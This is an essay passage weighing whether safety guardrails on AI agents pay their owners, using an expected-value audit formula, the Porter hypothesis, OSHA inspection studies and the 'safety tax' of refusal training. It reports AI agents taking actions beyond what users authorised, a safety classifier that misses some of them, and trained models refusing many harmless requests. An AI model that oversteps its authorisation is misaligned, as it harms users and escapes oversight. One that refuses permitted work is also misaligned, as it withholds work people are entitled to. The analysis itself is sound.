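Careful firms may also be better run in other ways. EY found that companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI problems had an average of 4.5 of ten recommended controls in place, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. The controls may have prevented losses, or good managers may both install controls and avoid mistakes.

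Finally, people may take more risk once they feel protected, which economists call risk compensation. Auto mode lets users leave an agent running for hours, and one customer, Nuro, has agents work overnight. Longer runs give the agent more chances to do damage. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, users would cancel the classifier's benefit if they exposed themselves to nearly eight times as many dangerous commands. The classifier would have no benefit over a more careful reviewer, even without the added exposure.

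Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This suggests extra risk-taking has not cancelled the benefit. However, users chose their own mode, and the figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show whether total harm fell.

### An audit formula

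A buyer can put most of these considerations into one sum:

A safety constraint's net gain per task is the expected loss it prevents, minus the expected value of the good tasks it blocks, minus its running cost. The expected loss prevented is the chance of an irreversible error, multiplied by the share of those errors the constraint catches and the loss each one would cause. The expected value blocked is the share of good tasks blocked multiplied by their value.

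Take some invented figures. An agent makes an irreversible error in one task in 10,000, and each error costs $50,000. The guardrail catches 80% of these errors, blocks 2% of good tasks worth $100 each, and costs $0.50 a task to run. The net gain is

$4.00 − $2.00 − $0.50 = $1.50 per task.

If each error costs $10,000 instead, the guardrail prevents only $0.80 of loss per task, which leaves the owner $1.70 worse off. The guardrail breaks even when an error costs $31,250.

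The share of errors a guardrail catches should count only those that would otherwise get through. If existing checks already stop half of the errors and the guardrail catches 80% of the rest, it prevents only 40% of the original errors. When an error costs $50,000, the gain of $1.50 from the guardrail becomes a loss of $0.50.

The owner can measure the costs fairly easily. A trial on 1,000 harmless tasks would show that the share blocked is between about 1% and 3%. The chance of an irreversible error and the size of the loss are much harder to estimate, and they largely determine the answer. The table shows the net gain per task with the other invented figures held fixed.

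| Chance of irreversible error | Loss of $10,000 | Loss of $50,000 | Loss of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | −$2.42 | −$2.10 | −$0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −$1.70 | $1.50 | $17.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5.50 | $37.50 | $197.50 |

Experience doesn't quickly show whether the guardrail makes money. An agent that completes 10,000 tasks without an irreversible error could still have an error rate as high as three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. If each such error costs $50,000, the guardrail could be doing anything from losing its owner nearly $2.50 a task to gaining them $9.50.

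Surveys do not help much either. In EY's survey, 99% of companies reported losses from AI-related risks, while in McKinsey's only about 8% reported an AI-related incident. The two clearly measured different things, since EY's list includes setbacks to sustainability goals. EY's figure of $4.4 million is a company's average loss from all its AI problems, so a seller who entered it as the loss from one error would overstate the gain, at nearly $350 a task.

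Suppose the error would ruin the firm, and the firm's future earnings are worth $10 million. The chance of ruin must then be far below one in 10,000 tasks, because at that rate a firm that runs 100 tasks a day would last only 100 days on average. With the other figures unchanged, the guardrail breaks even at one ruinous error in 3.2 million tasks, or about one every 88 years. No firm can tell from its own records whether its agents would make such an error once in 50 years or once in 200.

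Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports measured rates for part of the formula. In tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

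The 0.4% false-block rate applies to each action, not each task. If the invented $100 task takes 50 actions, about 18% of harmless tasks will run into at least one false block. If every false block ended the task, an error would have to cost about $225,000 for the classifier to break even, with the other invented figures unchanged. But Claude usually finds another way to proceed after a false block. If each retry costs $1, the break-even cost of an error falls to about $8,400.

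### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have argued over an older version of the claim since 1991, when Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that strict environmental rules often make firms more competitive. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argue that having to pollute less can lead a firm to find waste in its processes and invent ways to remove it. The savings, which they call "innovation offsets", can exceed the cost of complying. For example, when regulations required Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, the company spent $250,000 on a new process that saved $2.4 million a year.

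Porter and van der Linde argue that firms can miss these savings because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They are answering the objection that a firm that wants profit would have found the savings already. As evidence, they cite a voluntary American programme in which companies reviewed their lighting. Nearly 80% of the resulting projects paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. The programme shows that firms overlook savings, but it used advice and persuasion, not prohibitions.

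Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that offsets are special cases and are tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared $102 billion of American spending on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. Case studies of successful firms cannot show how common such successes are.

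*The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) reviews the theories that could make Porter right. One relies on a fault in the agent. A manager keeps postponing a profitable investment because the cost comes now and the benefit later, and regulation forces the manager to act. Another relies on the reactions of others. Every firm spends too little on research because rivals copy the results, so a rule that binds them all can raise all their profits.

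The evidence that regulation leads firms to innovate is fairly good, but the evidence that innovation covers the cost of regulation is much weaker. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, in which innovation improved business performance but not enough to offset the direct burden of regulation. The effect also depends on the time horizon. In a study of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains in the third and fourth years more than made up for the loss.

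Later reviews mostly reach similar conclusions. Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for countries and regions than for single firms or industries. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* concludes that the benefits of innovation do not appear to outweigh the costs for regulated firms, although the harm to their competitiveness is small. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited studies. These most often confirmed that regulation spurs innovation, but were much more likely to reject the claim that firms become more competitive as a result.

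Results also vary with the policy and the country's level of development. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) finds that environmental taxes raise productivity in developed economies and have little effect in developing ones, while public spending on the environment lowers productivity in both.

### Workplace inspections

Random safety inspections provide a better test than surveys because firms don't choose whether to be inspected. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson examined random inspections in California by OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. They compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no change in sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

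The US Department of Labor rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the original draw, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. They also did not measure profit. They found no detectable damage to sales or survival, which does not establish a gain. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* still called inspections a "bottom line booster" in its headline. The article mentioned slight gains in sales and survival among inspected firms, but these were too small to distinguish from chance.

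The same researchers later studied 13,251 dangerous workplaces in a federal lottery for inspections. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, each inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4%, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. The study found no significant effect on business outcomes. The 4% estimate is probably too low, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson and colleagues (2023) estimated the reduction at 9% over five years.

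These studies give good evidence that inspections protect workers at little visible cost to employers. That would justify inspections even if they added nothing to profits.

### What safety training costs a model

Developers can also make an AI model safer by training it to refuse harmful requests. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability a "safety tax". *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a broader measure that also suits an audit: how much usefulness a model loses on harmless requests compared with a version without safety training.

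In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of loss in a small, seven-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table compares the model before safety training with the same model after training with an existing method, STAR-1, and with their own. General ability is the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Version | General ability | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
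|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 65.5 | 44.0 | 5% |
| STAR-1 | 61.5 | 82.8 | 35% |
| SAVeR² | 64.8 | 92.8 | 48% |

SAVeR² nearly eliminates the loss of general ability, but the model then refuses almost half of the harmless requests. These requests look like harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be much lower. When Sun and colleagues added training on harmless requests, refusals fell to 22%, but the model became slightly less safe.

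Their method protects reasoning by adjusting each training step. Let *s* be the change to the model that would most improve safety and *r* the change that would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s* · *r* / |*r*|²) · *r*,

which removes the part of *s* that works against *r*. For small enough steps, the safety update then no longer lowers reasoning performance. Without this correction, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 93.1 to 90.6.

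A larger model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 73.8 on general ability after SAVeR², up from 73.4. This gain does not show that safety training improves reasoning, because SAVeR² also trains the model on mathematics and coding problems.

Some of the loss comes from poor training data. Developers often teach a model to refuse by having it imitate examples of another model's reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrites these examples to resemble the model's own reasoning. Compared with ordinary training on the same two datasets, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% and 21.2% while maintaining safety. Better methods can therefore make the loss much smaller, but that does not make safety training a net gain.

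### Reserving expensive safeguards for dangerous tasks

Developers can also reduce the cost of safety by protecting only the tasks that need it. The online essay *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* responds to the objection that a developer who spends heavily on safety will lose customers to one who doesn't. If a safeguard makes an action 100 times as expensive but applies to only 0.1% of actions, total costs rise by only about 10%. The essay suggests using specially vetted models for tasks such as changing a company's main database. It concedes that this would fail if the danger were spread across many tasks.

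In the invented example with a $10,000 loss, a guardrail on every task loses the owner $1.70 per task. If the owner can identify the riskiest 1% of tasks, and these account for 90% of irreversible errors, a guardrail on those tasks alone gains $69.50 per protected task, or about $0.70 averaged over all tasks. Even at $50 per protected task, 100 times the original cost, the guardrail would still gain $0.20 averaged over all tasks.

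The sorting need not be very accurate. At the original running cost, the guardrail pays for itself if the selected 1% of tasks account for just over 3% of the errors. This leaves the other 99% of tasks unprotected, which an owner can accept if each error costs $10,000, but not if a single error could destroy the firm.

Anthropic's classifier also concentrates its checks on riskier actions. It skips file edits inside the user's project, which developers can review and undo. A fast filter checks riskier actions, and slower reasoning follows only when the filter flags one. MIT Sloan's *4 areas where companies need AI guardrails* advises companies to put controls where oversight matters most, based on interviews with 48 leaders rather than measured returns. Workplace inspections provide stronger evidence for targeting. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice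 as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where inspections were expected to prevent the most.

### Safeguards that protect other people

A safeguard that lowers its owner's return can still be worth having, because it may also prevent losses to other people. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, and that the total is larger when it includes injured workers' lost earnings. Palmer and colleagues accepted environmental rules but argued that their benefits to society must justify their costs. Even Porter and van der Linde wanted to keep regulation where innovation does not cover the cost of complying.

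Suppose each irreversible error in the invented example costs the owner $10,000 and customers another $30,000. The guardrail still costs the owner a net $1.70 per task, but the owner and customers together gain $0.70. An owner who considers only profit will not install it unless the law requires it or customers are entitled to full compensation for their losses.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to use safety techniques that are easy to add and take little away from a model's abilities. Making a safeguard easier to add and less harmful to those abilities is therefore a good way to spread it. Telling owners that the safeguard pays may also persuade them, if the claim is true.

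But an owner who installs a guardrail for profit has no reason to keep it when the profit disappears. Suppose an error costs the owner $50,000 and other people another $50,000. At one error in 10,000 tasks, the guardrail earns the owner $1.50 a task. If a better model halves the error rate, the guardrail loses the owner $0.50 a task, and the owner will want to remove it, although it still saves everyone combined a net $1.50 a task.
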